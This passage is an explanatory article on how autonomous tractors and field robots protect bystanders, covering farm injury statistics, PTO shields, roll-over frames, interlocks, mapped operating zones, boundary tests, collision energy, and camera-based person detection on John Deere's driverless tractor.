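# Safety of autonomous farm machinery around people: guards, confirmation prompts and user autonomy

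## Farm machine injuries and what changes when the driver leaves

Farm machinery ranges from tractors and the implements they pull to combine harvesters, sprayers and small field robots. People work close to it every day, and agriculture has one of the worst records of fatal injury of any industry. Some of these machines are now autonomous, which means they carry out a field task with no operator aboard or continuously in control. Removing the driver takes one person out of danger, but it also removes the person who used to watch for bystanders. A bystander is anyone near the machine who is not operating it, including workers on foot, family members and children.

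Manufacturers try to replace the driver's watchfulness with physical guards, sensors, mapped boundaries and a remote supervisor, who may have to confirm a command before the machine acts. How well these measures protect people, and how much they delay the farmer and limit the farmer's choices, depend a good deal on how farm machines injure people.

### How farm machines hurt people

Most serious machine injuries happen in one of four ways. In an overturn, a tractor tips sideways on a slope or at the edge of a ditch, or rears over backwards, and crushes the driver. In a run-over, a wheel or an implement passes over somebody on the ground, sometimes a driver who has just climbed down. In an entanglement, a moving part catches a sleeve, a bootlace or a hand. That part is typically the power take-off (PTO), the rotating shaft by which a tractor drives an attached implement, but augers, the big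 screws that move grain, also entangle people. Crushing happens when a person stands between two heavy things and one of them moves.

Clemson Agricultural Safety's *Ag Injury News Report* (2026), which collects headlines from American local news, includes all four kinds of accident. In April 2026 a 70-year-old farmer in Iowa County died when his tractor overturned, and a cultivator pinned a woman against a pickup. In June a 68-year-old man died after becoming entangled in machinery. In September a tractor ran over a man in Boone County. These headlines can't be used to calculate injury rates, but they give a fair idea of what the statistics count.

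Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), provisionally counts 29 deaths in agriculture, forestry and fishing in the year to March 2026. Twenty-two were workers and seven were members of the public, including three children. HSE's *Agriculture, forestry and fishing statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) gives a provisional total of 27 for the year before. HSE puts the sector's fatal injury rate at 8.09 per 100,000 workers, compared with 0.37 across all industries.

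About half of the latest deaths, 14 of 29, involved machines or vehicles. *NFU urges culture change following latest fatality figures* (Stephens, 2026), published by the National Farmers' Union, reports that six of the 22 workers died in incidents with machinery and five in transport incidents. Transport also killed two of the children and one other member of the public. Some of the union's other subtotals do not add up, but its eight transport deaths match HSE's count of people killed by moving or overturning vehicles. One year is a small sample. Over five years, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), 23% of worker deaths in the sector came from a moving vehicle striking somebody, compared with 17% in all industries.

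In the United States, agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting had 475 work deaths in 2024, or 20.9 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers, according to federal figures reported by Construction Dive, a trade news site. That total includes loggers and fishing crews, whose work is far more dangerous than farming. *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists farm occupations separately. It gives 175 deaths (19.4 per 100,000) among farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers and 147 (19.0) among hired agricultural workers, compared with a rate of 3.3 for all American workers. The American farm rates are more than twice the British one, but they are not directly comparable because the American census includes crashes on public roads and the British figures leave them out.

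The share of deaths on American farms caused by machinery is less clear. BLS's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) lists 98 deaths in off-road vehicle overturns and 213 deaths of people struck, caught or compressed by running powered equipment, but both numbers cover every industry.

Older farmers account for a large share of deaths in farm work. People over 65 made up half of the worker deaths on British farms in 2025/26. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that in the United States between 2003 and 2017, farmers and other agricultural managers made up 14% of all workplace deaths at age 55 and over, and little more than 2% below that age. These figures partly reflect how many farmers keep working late in life, so they do not measure how much riskier the same job becomes with age.

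The best-known American figures on farm injuries and deaths among children are also the oldest. WDEZ, a Wisconsin radio station, repeated from a news release that about 33 children are seriously injured every day and one dies about every three days. Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health (2025) traces the injury figure to an estimate of 11,942 injuries in 2014, and the death figure to an average of 115 deaths a year between 1995 and 2000. The death figure is therefore still in circulation although it describes farms of a generation ago. Cultivate Safety (2020), a child-safety website, lists machinery as the leading cause of those deaths.

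Perhaps the most important figure for designers of driverless machines is that nearly two-thirds of the injuries happen to young children who are not working, according to Marshfield Clinic Research Institute, which houses the national children's centre for farm safety. These children have had no training and have read no warning labels. HSE's farm inspector, Wayne Owen, would keep young children out of the farm workplace, in a fenced area such as a farmhouse garden. Nine children died on British farms in the last five years, which suggests that designers cannot count on children being kept away from machines.

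### The order of protection

ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, sets out three steps for reducing risk. Engineers first try to remove the hazard through design. If a hazard remains, they put a safeguard between it and the person. They rely on warnings, training and instructions only for the risk that is still left. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) refers designers of partly or wholly driverless machines to this standard.

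A designer could remove the PTO's spinning shaft, which can catch people, by driving the implement with a hydraulic hose or an electric motor instead. If the shaft has to stay, a guard (a physical barrier) can cover it, and an interlock can stop it unless some condition holds, such as a closed cover or an occupied seat. A sticker telling people to keep clear is the last choice. The measures are ranked this way because some depend more than others on what people do. Removing the shaft protects a tired farmer and a three-year-old equally well, whereas a sticker protects only somebody who reads it, believes it and remembers it at the right moment.

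Leaving out the driver opens up some options at the top of this order. A cab and a driver's wage both favour large machines, so without them a designer can consider smaller ones. Precision Farming Dealer's *Ag Autonomy's State of the State*, a talk by the consultant Chris Hunsaker, describes a lightweight solar-powered weeder that looks nothing like a traditional implement. Hunsaker argues for small machines on economic grounds, because when one of ten breaks down, the other nine keep working. A light, slow machine also does less harm if it hits somebody its sensors failed to detect. On a full-size tractor, much of what replaces the driver still depends on human attention, which puts it at the other end of the order. A prompt that asks a distant farmer to confirm that the way is clear is closer to the sticker than to the guard, because it works only if the farmer looks carefully before answering.

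### From manual to autonomous

The same ISO standard, ISO 18497-1:2024, defines terms for different levels of automation. On a "manual non-automated" machine, the operator controls every function throughout the work, for instance by raising and lowering the implement with a lever. On a partially automated machine, the operator remains in control throughout, but some functions follow rules automatically. For example, the operator sets a working height and the machine holds the implement there. A semi-autonomous machine does some whole tasks alone and needs an operator for others, like a cultivator that works certain fields by itself and others under manual control. An autonomous machine completes all the tasks of its defined operation without an operator. ISO's example is a cultivating machine that does all of its field work that way.

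FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) reports a forecast that tractors will be semi-autonomous for the next few years, with farmers driving them to the field and then switching them to autonomous work for jobs such as cultivation or drilling. The forecast comes from a report by Hexagon, which sells positioning technology for these machines, though it is fairly modest for a supplier.

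ISO says its four terms describe combinations of functions and modes, not levels or categories of machine. One tractor, for example, can steer itself while a person controls the implement. The committee therefore rejected the six levels of SAE J3016, the scale used for self-driving cars. It argued that farm machines vary too much for a designer to work out from a level which protection a machine needs.

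ISO defines autonomous mode as operation without operator interaction, and it counts a person helping the machine with an exception as interaction. AgriNews (2025) quotes a John Deere manager explaining that when the company's driverless tractor comes upon an obstacle, the farmer can instruct it by phone to go around and carry on. Under a strict reading of ISO's definition, the tractor is not autonomous at that point, which is when safety matters most. The industry still calls it autonomous, and this looser usage does little harm as long as nobody takes the word to mean that no human is involved.

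### What the driver used to do

Steering was the easiest part of the driver's job to automate. The rest was mostly noticing things, and a mix of devices and people now does that work.

| What the driver did for safety | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|
| Looked ahead and to the sides for people | Cameras or other sensors that detect an obstacle and stop the machine |
| Looked behind at the implement | Rear-facing cameras, and a remote supervisor who checks the pictures |
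| Heard a shout | Usually nobody; a bystander has to reach an emergency stop or contact the supervisor |
| Noticed a child and slowed down in case it ran | Detection software, once the child is in view; adults on the farm, who keep children away |
| Kept clear of ditches, roads and soft ground | A mapped operating zone for fixed features; whoever inspects the field for the rest |
| Checked around the machine before starting | The person who sets it up, and a start-up alarm for anybody that person missed |
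| Felt a strange vibration or smelled smoke | Fault monitoring that brings the machine to a stop |
| Switched off before clearing a blockage | Whoever walks out to the machine |

A remote supervisor is a person away from the machine who receives its alerts and can stop, release or redirect it. The operating zone is the mapped area that the machine must not leave while working.

Some of these changes look like improvements. Hunsaker notes that John Deere's second-generation kit has 16 cameras, which cover the implement and the full circle around the tractor. No driver can look in every direction at once, and a driver's attention can lapse late at night while the cameras keep recording. However, the software may not recognise what the cameras record.

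Less has been done to replace the driver's hearing. A driver with the window open might have heard a scream, but none of the headings in ISO 18497-1 deals with the machine detecting sounds from a person in trouble. Its headings on audible indications and audible alarms cover sounds the machine makes to warn people.

The supervisor also gives the tractor less attention than the driver did. Farmers can run the combine or haul grain while the tractor tills by itself, which the Deere manager in AgriNews presents as an advantage. Commercially it is one, but it also means that the person responsible for the tractor may be driving another machine. At U.S. Sugar in Florida, one operator at a command station oversees several tractors at once, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *US Sugar Launches Largest Deployment of Autonomous Tractors in Sugar Industry*.

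Removing the driver seems most dangerous when someone has to clear a blockage. A driver who stopped the engine, pocketed the key and climbed down knew that nobody else was going to start the machine. With a remote supervisor, one person may have an arm in the machine while the person who can start it is half a mile away. People will also still have to walk up to driverless machines for other reasons. AgWeb's *Solving the Labor Gap* reports that the Ledford family's driverless tractor stopped three or four times in 1,200 acres because it had come too close to a pre-set boundary. That is a good record for reliability, but each time somebody had to go out to the field and reboot the tractor, which brought them close to a machine that was about to start again.

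### What the empty cab gains

Still, removing the driver has a large and certain benefit, because a driver who isn't aboard can't be crushed when the tractor overturns or fall under its wheels. Older farmers may benefit most, since so many of those killed are over 65. Driverless orchard sprayers also prevent slower harm by keeping drivers away from the spray. Hunsaker mentions one such sprayer, GUSS, which already works in hundreds of fields.

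A farmer who drives a hybrid tractor to the field can still overturn it on the way. An empty cab also does not protect people on the ground, who suffer the run-overs and many of the entanglements. Their safety depends entirely on the substitutes listed in the table. There is too little injury data on autonomous machines to tell yet whether replacing the driver saves lives overall.

### How many are at work

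The figure most often given for the area farmed by autonomous tractors in 2026 is over one million acres. It appears on the web page of the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop*, held in Pittsburgh in November. The organisers say that tractors from several manufacturers farmed that area during the North American spring season, three times as much as in 2025. They put the word "citation" after the claim but name no source, and no original publication of the number has been found. They also don't explain whether a field that a tractor tilled and then planted counts once or twice.

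There is some reason for caution about the page's other numbers. It reports that investment in agricultural robotics surged to more than $4 billion in 2026, but PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Agtech Report* found that venture funding for all agricultural technology fell by a third from a year earlier, to roughly $2.4 billion, in the first half of 2026. The two totals may measure different things. The acreage is best treated as the organisers' estimate, and even if accurate, it is small compared with the 85.4 million acres of soybeans alone that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates American farmers planted in 2026.

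Individual deployments are easier to measure. Morgan (2026), in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*, describes Quint Pottinger of Kentucky, who plants 2,000 acres of row crops with a driverless retrofit kit on a smaller tractor. U.S. Sugar announced five driverless tractors in *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar* (2026), though they do not necessarily work all of the company's 255,000 acres. Solinftec, a robot maker, says it has more than 100 field robots on American farms. Larger numbers usually measure something other than driverless work. John Deere (2025) reported that farmers used its See & Spray system, which aims herbicide at individual weeds, on more than five million acres in 2025. That figure counts use of an automated function and does not show whether anyone was in the cab. The law also affects where driverless machines can spread,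 most visibly in California, which has historically required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment.

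## Guards, interlocks, boundaries and speed limits

Shields over spinning shafts, roll-over frames, interlocks, mapped boundaries and speed limits don't need to detect people to work, so a child whom the cameras miss still gets whatever protection they offer. However, each addresses only some of the ways farm machines hurt people, and a few fail in normal farm conditions.

### The PTO shield

At full recommended speed, a PTO shaft turns 540 or 1,000 times a minute, which is 9 or nearly 17 turns a second. Penn State Extension's *Power Take-Off (PTO) Safety* describes how a bootlace, a cuff or long hair snags on the shaft, often on a pin or bolt that sticks out at a joint. The shaft winds it in, and the person instinctively pulls back, which tightens the wrap. If the cloth does not tear, the shaft may pull the arm or leg around with it.

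Human reactions are too slow to prevent entanglement in a power take-off (PTO) shaft. Penn State Extension considers half a second a relatively quick reaction, but in that time the shaft makes four and a half turns at 540 turns a minute and more than eight at 1,000. NICC's *PTO Safety Tips*, a leaflet from a community college in Iowa, says the shaft pulls at seven feet (2.1 metres) a second at the lower speed and 13 feet (4 metres) a second at the higher. It assumes a reaction time of three-quarters of a second, so the slower shaft would take in about 5¼ feet (1.6 metres) before the person realised the danger. A fact sheet from NASD, an American farm safety database, uses the same figures for the slower shaft and adds that the PTO is one of the slowest entanglement hazards on a farm.

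A power take-off shaft is still dangerous when throttled down. Penn State Extension reports that many entanglements happen at a half or a quarter of the recommended speed. At a quarter of 540 turns a minute, the shaft turns about once every half second, and one turn can be enough to trap a sleeve.

A complete shield covers the whole driveline from tractor to implement. A fixed "master shield" on the tractor extends around the stub where the shaft connects, and another shield covers the connection on the implement. Between them, a plastic or metal tube encloses the shaft. The tube rides on bearings and normally spins with the shaft, but it stops when somebody touches it while the shaft keeps turning inside, so clothing that brushes against the tube isn't wound in. On some machines, a small chain holds the tube still all the time.

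If damage jams the tube against the shaft, the two turn together and the guard becomes as dangerous as a bare shaft, although it still looks like a guard. Penn State Extension therefore advises farmers to switch off the tractor and spin the tube by hand after attaching it. A guard is also inadequate if it covers only the straight part of the shaft, because the joints at each end, where the pins and bolts are, remain exposed. NICC says that over half of PTO incidents involve unshielded shafts and that about 70% of entanglement areas include a coupling at one end. It gives no source for either figure, so they are only a rough guide.

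The shield works just as well with nobody in the cab, but one rarer accident may be worse without a driver. If the hitch between tractor and implement breaks, the shaft can pull apart, and the half still attached to the tractor swings wildly and may hit anyone in range. A driver would probably notice the noise, but a driverless tractor needs another way to detect the fault, such as sensing a sudden drop in the load on the shaft. The PTO is the best known of many hazards from rotating parts. Ag Safety and Health Community of Practice's *Mechanical Hazards* (2025) notes that almost every field machine has at least one rotating part, many of which can entangle people, citing post-hole diggers and manure spreaders as examples.

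### Roll-over frames and seat belts

A roll-over protective structure (ROPS) is a frame, bar or reinforced cab that absorbs impact energy when a tractor overturns. It works best with a seat belt. According to *Improving Tractor Safety*, a study of folding frames, the frame and belt together keep the driver inside a standard volume around the seat, even if the tractor keeps rolling down a slope. A driver without a belt can fall out of that space and end up underneath the frame.

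*Injury severity related to overturn characteristics of tractors* (Myers, Cole and Westneat, 2009) notes that early studies found more deaths when a tractor rolled beyond 90 degrees, the point at which it lies on its side. This is a reason to design frames that stop the roll there and are strong enough not to collapse.

Estimates of the share of overturn deaths a frame prevents range from 71% to 99%, depending on whether drivers wear the belt. In 1993, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health estimated that putting frames on every American tractor would cut the overturn death rate by at least 71%. *An exploration of rollover protective structures (ROPS) rebate program media coverage* gives the 99% figure, which applies to a frame and belt together and covers serious injuries as well as deaths.

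*Effectiveness of roll-over protective structures in reducing farm tractor fatalities* (Reynolds and Groves, 2000) is a systematic review of the literature that later researchers cite as evidence that the frames work. The exact size of the effect will remain somewhat uncertain, because nobody could ethically assign farmers at random to unprotected tractors. Farmers who wear belts may also drive more carefully or work on gentler slopes, which would make the frames look more effective than they are. Still, the effect seems much too large for such differences to account for all of it.

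Frames could save many lives because overturns account for so many tractor deaths. CDC's *Public Health Focus*, a review by the American public health agency from the early 1990s, estimated that overturns caused between 46% of tractor deaths in Minnesota and 76% in Georgia, and about 132 deaths a year nationally. If the 71% estimate is right, frames on every tractor would have prevented more than 90 of those deaths each year.

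American manufacturers have fitted rollover frames as standard since 1985, but tractors last for decades, and *A Solution to Prevent and Minimize the Consequences of Accidents* repeats an estimate that 1.6 million American tractors have none. New York began paying farmers a rebate in 2006 to add frames to older machines. Even a frame may not protect the driver, because some owners remove it, fold it down or leave the seat belt off, as Hoy points out in *Farm Tractor Rollover Protection*. Folding frames are useful in orchards, where fixed ones catch on branches. But *Machinery Safety and Ergonomics* reports that overturns in the field accounted for about 75% of tractor deaths in Italy between 2010 and 2018, and that in most of these cases the frame was missing or out of use.

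Some drivers die in rollovers despite having a frame, and *Energy Absorption in Actual Tractor Rollovers with Different Tire Configurations* says these deaths have led researchers and standards committees to ask whether the official strength tests suit modern tractors. A frame does not prevent a rollover, and on a driverless tractor it is useful only when a farmer drives the machine to the field. To protect people on the ground, the designer has to keep the tractor from tipping over, for example with a tilt alarm, a lower speed or a route that avoids the steepest slopes.

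### The seat switch, step by step

PTO shields and roll-over frames work without any control system. An interlock needs one, which gives it more ways to fail. The seat switch is the most familiar interlock on a tractor, and in a typical arrangement it works like this:

1. The designer sets a condition, for instance that the PTO may turn only while somebody is sitting in the driver's seat.
2. A switch under the cushion closes under the driver's weight and opens when the driver gets up.
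3. A controller reads the switch. It usually waits a moment before acting, so that a driver who bounces over a furrow does not stop the work.
4. If the seat is still empty, the controller disengages the PTO or shuts off the engine.
5. The shaft and the implement run down until they stop.

The last step is often the most dangerous because heavy rotating parts keep turning after the power is cut. Suppose the controller waits one second and the implement takes another five to slow evenly from 540 turns a minute to a stop. The shaft makes nine turns during the wait and about 22 more as it slows. Nearly five seconds after the driver left the seat, it is still turning at a quarter of its full speed, which is fast enough to entangle a person. A driver in a hurry can reach the shaft sooner than that.

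Designers can add a brake that makes moving parts stop sooner after shutdown, or a lock that holds a cover shut until the parts behind it have stopped. Without either, the driver has to wait. A tractor manual reposted by ManualsOnline tells drivers to stop the engine and make sure the driveline has stopped before they adjust, connect or clean anything.

The switch can also jam in the closed position, so that the controller treats an empty seat as occupied. A careful designer wires the circuit so that a broken wire stops the machine, just as an empty seat does, and may add a second switch so that the controller can compare the two. Drivers can also defeat a seat switch, for example by putting a weight on the seat.

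A working seat switch still leaves many people unprotected. Penn State Extension describes four PTO accidents, and a seat switch would probably not have prevented at least two of them. In one, a farmer had finished blowing silage into a silo and was walking up to the tractor to turn off the PTO when his bootlace caught on the shaft. Blowers, grain augers and elevators run from a parked tractor with nobody on it, so a tractor that does these jobs has to allow the PTO to turn with the seat empty. In another accident, a small boy riding on his father's tractor slipped off into the shaft. The father was aboard, so the switch would not have stopped the PTO.

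The same gap affects anybody who works around an implement while someone else drives. In January 2026, a farm worker in Queensland suffered serious leg injuries in the moving parts of a tractor-attached vegetable harvester while their team was harvesting, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Workplace incident*. Investigators have not yet confirmed the cause. Before clearing a blockage, WorkSafe Queensland advises people to stop the tractor, disconnect the drive to the attachment and let the moving parts come to rest. A seat switch can enforce some of these steps for the driver, but not for a worker at the back of the machine.

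An autonomous machine works with its seat empty, so a seat switch no longer gives the controller useful information. Designers have to tie the interlock to another condition, such as a closed cover, a shut gate or the position of the switch between manual and autonomous mode. Japan's agricultural research organisation, NARO, requires two simple interlocks of this type in its official test for robot tractors, *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021). A tractor must not start autonomous work while it is in manual mode or while its autonomous system has a fault.

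Designers can't simply copy these interlocks from factories. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that the engineers who built a kiwifruit-picking robot reviewed the safety systems on autonomous industrial vehicles and concluded that they could not cope with the variability of an orchard. No standard fitted the robot when they started, so they designed its safety system around ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of control systems.

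### How a machine stays in its operating zone

Interlocks control a machine's moving parts, and an operating zone limits where the whole machine can go. The machine continually checks its position against the edge of the zone as it works.

That position comes mainly from satellites. On its own, a satellite receiver can be wrong by a few metres, which is enough to put a tractor in a ditch or on a footpath. A reference station, which is a second receiver at a precisely known location nearby, can remove most of the error. The station works out how far off its own satellite reading is and sends the correction to the tractor. Engineers call this real-time kinematic positioning, or RTK. World Agritech's *Daedong / Kioti goes autonomous* reports that a Korean tractor with RTK locates itself to within 2 cm when standing still and 7 cm when working.

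Satellites give the position of the tractor's antenna, which is usually on the roof. On a side slope of five degrees, an antenna three metres up sits about 26 cm to one side of the point on the ground below the tractor's centre. Machines therefore often carry tilt sensors, inertial sensors that measure turning and acceleration, and sensors that count axle turns. Under NARO's 2026 rules, a machine that adds an inertial sensor to its satellite receiver counts as a different model from one that relies on satellites alone.

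The machine must also allow for whatever it is pulling. A wide cultivator can swing over the boundary while the tractor is still well inside, so NARO requires both to stay within the zone.

With accuracy this good, stopping distance becomes the larger problem. A tractor moving at 3 metres a second travels 1.5 metres before the brakes act if it takes half a second to respond, and another 2.25 metres before it stops if it then decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The stop command must therefore come nearly four metres before the edge, a distance far larger than the 7 cm of position error. At 1 metre a second, the same tractor needs only about 75 cm to stop.

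Designers can also make the machine stop before it gets near the edge of the field. Konya and Kikuchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test*, describe a hazard in which faulty steering, caused for example by a program error, almost takes a tractor out of the field as it turns on the headland, the strip at the end where machines turn round. In their list of safeguards, the tractor stops if it strays too far from its planned route, leaves the work area or detects a fault in one of its own parts. A supervisor can also stop it by hand, and signs warn passers-by. Their entry under "inherently safe design", the best kind of protection, is "none", so all the protection against this hazard depends on working electronics or attentive people.

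Konya and Kikuchi point out that earlier farm robots generally ran on rails or along buried wires, worked inside greenhouses and barns, or were small. A robot tractor weighs more than a tonne and works in an open field, and in their field tests people walked along the farm roads beside the field. Unlike a fence or a bank of earth, a mapped boundary doesn't physically stop the tractor. It protects people on the roads as long as the tractor stays inside it, but it doesn't protect anyone who walks into the field.

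### When the position or the link fails

If the machine loses the satellite signal, for instance under trees, it can estimate its position for a while from its inertial sensors and the turns of its wheels, but the estimate soon gets worse. A heading error of one degree puts the machine 17 cm off course after 10 metres and 1.7 metres off after 100. A cautious design therefore lets it continue for only a short distance before it makes a protective stop, which is a stop the machine makes by itself when it detects a danger or a fault.

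The correction signal can fail too. While Konya and Kikuchi's institute was testing robot combine harvesters, the battery voltage dropped at the reference station at the edge of the field, and a combine stopped automatically. The stop was safe, but it means a weak station battery can halt a harvest.

A wrong position is more dangerous than a missing one, because the machine has no obvious reason to stop. The position can be wrong if somebody moves the reference station without resetting it, or if satellite signals bounce off a metal barn on their way to the antenna. One way to guard against such errors is to separate the system that plans the route from the system that enforces the boundary. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) applies this idea to driverless vehicles in factories. It requires that the vehicle not plan a path that leads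 to a collision, and that it stop before entering a danger zone even if it has planned an unsafe path. On a farm, this separation works fully only if the two systems do not share a satellite receiver, since a single wrong position would otherwise affect both.

Losing the data link is a separate problem, because the machine may still have an exact position but nobody can stop it remotely. Commonly, the operator's control unit sends a short message several times a second, and the machine stops if the messages cease. In NARO's test, the tractor must stop by itself when communication with the handheld control fails. This rule is sensible for the tractors the test covers, whose operator stands in or near the field. It could be expensive for a farmer who supervises over a patchy mobile network, because every gap in coverage would stop the work. If the maker lets the machine keep working through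 those gaps, only the machine's own sensors can stop it during that time.

### How the standard and the tests treat a crossing

The third part of ISO 18497, published in 2024, deals with operating zones. ISO says it sets out principles for designing systems that prevent "unintended excursions" beyond the zone's boundary. A 2022 draft required the design to prevent the machine from missing the boundary, detecting it too late, misclassifying it or locating it wrongly.

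The standard does not specify where the zone's boundary runs or whether it is a fence, a ditch or a line on a map, so a machine could meet the standard and still drive into a pond that the farmer forgot to mark. It also does not cover driving on public roads. The European edition lists the legal safety requirements that this part of the standard helps to meet. The list includes reliable control systems, but not starting, stopping or protection from moving parts.

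The fourth part covers testing. ISO gives its test procedures as examples in an annex, so a manufacturer can use a different method. One example is a French boundary test called ARPA 3, according to the web page *ARPA 3* from agrifoodTEF, a European network of test sites that offers the test to manufacturers.

*Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the French test, which uses an irregular, roughly whale-shaped field with both sharp and wide corners. The field's size depends on the size of the robot, and its edge can be a physical barrier or a virtual line. The robot covers the whole area in the first run and follows the outline in the second. In the third, the testers give it a route that crosses the boundary. This run is the most useful because it shows whether the boundary system works when the route is wrong. A drone and a laser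 tracker record the result. agrifoodTEF says that neither the robot nor its tools may cross the line. If they do, the robot must go into a safe state.

Other countries' tests are simpler, and they measure somewhat different things:

| Test | Where the machine works | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, NARO | A rectangle of at least 50 by 20 metres, at the highest permitted speed and with an implement attached | Finish the job with tractor and implement inside the zone |
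| France, agrifoodTEF | An irregular field with sharp and wide corners, including a route that crosses the edge | Keep robot and tools inside, or go into a safe state after a crossing |
| Britain, ARRNet | A marked course on which an operator sends commands to move, turn and stop | Respond within one second and never touch the boundary line |

The British procedure, *UGV Manual Control Test Procedure v1.1* (2025), comes from ARRNet, a research network on the regulation of farm robots. It tests whether a robot follows its operator's commands, so it provides little evidence of whether the robot can keep to a zone by itself. Its move-and-stop test requires only three successes in a row, so a robot that failed one attempt in ten would still pass 73% of the time.

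The Japanese rectangle is easier than the French field because it has only right-angled corners and the tractor follows a correct route, but the Japanese test has the advantage of using a full-size machine doing real work at its highest permitted speed. Rice transplanters work in paddies surrounded by low banks, so the Japanese testers use simulated banks to check that the machine stays in the field.

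None of these tests amounts to an international certificate, and Piovaccari and colleagues say no recognised certification process exists. The report from the French test belongs exclusively to the manufacturer that paid for it, so the manufacturer could keep a poor result from buyers. A technical representative of the manufacturer also sets up the robot for the test, and a farmer drawing a boundary in a hurry may not do it as well.

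### Speed, weight and bumpers

If every other protection fails and the machine hits somebody, the harm depends partly on how heavy it is and how fast it is going. A moving machine carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 227 kg (500-pound) robot moving at 0.9 metres a second (two miles an hour), a slow walking pace, has a kinetic energy of ½ × 227 × 0.9², or about 90 joules. California's workplace safety regulator has considered a weight and speed limit of this kind. A 15-tonne tractor at 6.7 metres a second (15 miles an hour) has about 337,000 joules, and the 1.9-tonne kiwifruit robot at 3 metres a second has about 8,550 joules.

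| Machine | Weight | Speed | Energy | Equivalent to dropping the machine from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small field robot | 227 kg | 0.9 m/s | about 90 J | 4 cm |
| Kiwifruit robot | 1,900 kg | 3 m/s | about 8,600 J | 46 cm |
| Large tractor | 15,000 kg | 6.7 m/s | about 337,000 J | 2.3 m |

The tractor is 66 times as heavy as the small robot and a little over seven times as fast, but it has about 3,700 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed. Halving a machine's speed therefore cuts its energy to a quarter, while halving its weight cuts it only by half.

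Only part of that energy goes into the person. When a heavy machine knocks someone clear, they end up moving at roughly the machine's speed, whether it weighs two tonnes or fifteen, so the injury from the blow itself depends mostly on speed. Weight matters more when the person can't move away because a wall or tree is behind them or they are already on the ground.

Konya and Kikuchi also list speed limits among the measures against overturning and leaving the work area. The strongest kind of limit is mechanical, such as a motor and gears that can't drive the machine faster than the limit. A software limit depends on a sensor measuring the speed correctly, so it can fail in the same ways as an interlock.

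Slow machines can also use contact bumpers. A typical bumper is a soft strip or sprung bar along the front, with a switch inside that cuts the drive and applies the brakes when the bumper touches something. To protect a person, the machine has to stop before the bumper is fully compressed. With the same braking as in the earlier example, a robot moving at 0.9 metres a second needs about 20 cm to stop, plus another 9 cm if its controls take a tenth of a second to respond. A thick bumper can provide that distance, but a tractor at 6.7 metres a second would need more than 11 metres, which no bumper could provide.

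Bumpers have practical problems even on slow machines. Tall crops and weeds can press on them and cause false stops, in which the machine stops although no person or real obstacle is at risk of being hit. A stiffer switch can prevent this, but it takes a harder push to trigger. A bumper mounted high enough to clear the crop can pass over a child lying on the ground. A bumper that covers only the front gives no protection from an implement that swings out sideways on a turn.

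A low speed also limits how much land a robot can cover. A robot with a working width of two metres covers about 0.65 hectares an hour at 0.9 metres a second, so a large farm would need several of them to replace one tractor. Hunsaker's case for fleets of small machines makes this limit easier to accept, though each extra machine is one more that people may have to approach.

### Blades, pinch points and people who are pinned

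The energy calculation covers only the movement of the whole machine, but much of the danger from a farm machine comes from its tools. The engine drives the mower blade or PTO shaft, which can take off a hand even when the machine is travelling at walking pace. Konya and Kikuchi's risk analysis covers tractors in the 58.8-kilowatt (80-horsepower) class. An engine of that size can produce 90 joules, the kinetic energy of the small robot, in under two thousandths of a second.

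Pinch points, where two parts close on each other, occur in folding implement arms, in hitches and in the picking gear of harvesting robots. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* lists crushing by the robot's moving modules as a hazard, in addition to being hit by the vehicle.

A machine that is barely moving can also pin a person. A 227 kg robot that can climb a 30% slope can push with about 640 newtons, roughly the weight of a 65 kg adult, for as long as its motors run. If it rolls onto someone and stops, a single wheel may carry about a quarter of its weight, or about 57 kg. An adult might get free, but a small child probably could not.

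A light, slow machine therefore still needs covers over its blades, and a stop has to halt the tools as well as the wheels. NARO's test requires both the tractor and its implement to stop when the operator gives the command. Makers can also limit how hard the motors push, so that the machine stalls against a person instead of crushing them. It is harder to decide what the machine should do after contact, because one that stops may leave its wheel on somebody's leg, while one that automatically reverses could drag a person whose clothes have caught in it.

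## Detecting a person and stopping in time

A tractor at field speed has to stop before it touches anybody, because no bumper is thick enough to stop it after contact. Its sensors must therefore detect a person while there is still room to brake. Before the tractor reaches the person, a sensor must record an image or an echo, software must determine whether it contains a person or an obstacle, a controller must order a stop, and the brakes must bring the machine to rest. The tractor keeps moving throughout, so a delay at any step means it travels farther before stopping.

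### From image to brakes

John Deere's driverless tractor shows how the steps fit together. Miller, in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, describes the first generation, which carried six pairs of cameras. An object appears in a slightly different place in the two images from a pair, and the nearer it is, the larger the shift. In the simplest arrangement, software can calculate the distance Z from

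Z = fB/s

where f is the focal length of the cameras, B is the gap between them and s is the shift. A distant object has only a small shift, so a small error in measuring s produces a large error in Z. At twice the distance, the error is about four times as large.

The software also assigns each pixel to a category such as soil, sky or tree. This takes about 100 milliseconds, during which a tractor moving at 6.7 metres a second (15 miles an hour) travels 67 cm. If something is in the way, or the software cannot recognise what is there, the vision unit sends the tractor a request to stop.

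As a precaution, the early tractors stopped for anything unfamiliar, including birds. Deere's engineers added a category called "floaters", and the tractor now drives on when it detects one, because birds fly away. In Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025), the head of Deere's robotics subsidiary recalls that at night a single moth in the lights could halt a 40,000-pound (18-tonne) machine. Each exception of this kind prevents some false stops, but it also means the tractor will drive at anything the software wrongly puts in the exempt category.

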